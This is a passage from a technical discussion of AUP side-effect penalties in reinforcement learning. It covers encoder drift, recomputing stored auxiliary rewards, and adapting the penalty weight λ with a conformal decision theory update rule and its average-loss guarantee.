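Dividing the auxiliary reward by its standard deviation over the anchor states avoids this, because the anchors don't depend on the agent's recent behaviour. It removes the effect of changes in the encoder's scale without hiding real changes in impact, but it can't correct a reversed or mixed feature.

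### Recomputing stored rewards

If realignment restores the old goal, auxiliary rewards stored before the update remain valid. Otherwise an off-policy agent has to store the original observations and recompute the rewards from them. Lange and Riedmiller (2010) recomputed the features of all stored experience after each update to their autoencoder, according to Yarats and colleagues, who consider this impractical in more complicated environments.

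The amount of recomputation depends on how many steps the agent stores and how often it trains on them. The DQN agent in SafeLife kept only 10,000 steps. If an agent trains on 64 stored steps for every 16 new ones and re-encodes observations only when it uses them, it recomputes about four auxiliary rewards per new step.

Recomputing penalties takes longer because the auxiliary Q-values have to be relearned first. If an agent recomputes its stored penalties immediately after an update, the new penalties are still based on outdated Q-values. PPO largely avoids the problem because it trains on data it has just collected.

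The fruit-fly experiments show how easily a memory can mix encoder versions. In Kutscher and colleagues' version of RE3, which rewards unfamiliar observations, a fixed random encoder reads features from the policy's own network. Those features change as the policy learns, which changes the fixed encoder's output, and the researchers re-encoded the method's memory for every round of data collection. An AUP designer who wants a frozen goal also has to freeze every network that feeds the encoder.

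The researchers also re-encoded the memory for APT, a method that rewards distance from remembered observations using a trained encoder. For Proto-RL, a similar method, they left 2,048 stored feature lists unchanged, so its reward compared features from different versions of the encoder. They trained each method only once and didn't compare any method with and without re-encoding, so the effect of this mixing is unknown.

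### Adjusting λ from observed harm

Instead of keeping the meaning of the penalty constant, a designer can adjust λ to hold observed harm at a chosen rate. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, developed a rule for this. Written so that a higher λ means more caution (they mostly use the opposite sign), it is

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α)

where ℓₜ is the loss observed after decision t, between 0 and 1, α is the target average loss and η is the step size. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.01, a fully harmful decision raises λ by 0.0095 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.0005. λ therefore stays level when one decision in 20 is harmful.

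Adding up the updates shows that the average loss over t decisions is exactly α + (λₜ₊₁ − λ₁)/(ηt). As long as λ cannot rise forever, the excess over α shrinks towards 0. This holds if the agent's decision rules are *eventually safe*, meaning that keeping λ at or above some value λ_safe for K decisions always brings their average loss down to α or less. The average loss is then at most

α + ((λ_safe − λ₁)/η + K)/t

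For example, with λ₁ = 0.1, λ_safe = 1 and K = 1, the average after 10,000 decisions is at most 0.0091 above the target.

The guarantee allows the decision rule to change at every step, so it can hold while the encoder drifts. In the room, where a shortcut through the object gains 0.1, λ has to exceed about 0.028 to deter the agent when the penalty is 3.6, and about 0.28 when it is 0.36. After enough accidents, the rule would raise λ to the higher level even if no one diagnosed the reversal. The higher λ would also increase the penalties on harmless actions, which might stop the agent from moving. If drift reduced the penalty for breaking the object to 0, no λ would deter the agent and the guarantee would no longer apply.

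An AUP policy also responds slowly to changes in λ, because λ affects its behaviour only through further training. The rule works more directly when an agent subtracts the penalty as it chooses each action. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* applies the rule this way to a penalty modelled on AUP.

The main obstacle is that somebody has to observe the harm. Lekeufack and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated robot crossing an area full of pedestrians, where the loss depended on the distance to the nearest person. Although the robot could measure that distance at every step, it still hit people when η was close to 0 and λ adapted too slowly. AUP is meant to limit side effects that nobody has listed, so there may be no comparable measurement. SafeLife's side-effect score could supply the loss, but designers reserve it for testing. A limit on average loss also gives little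 protection against an accident that must never happen.
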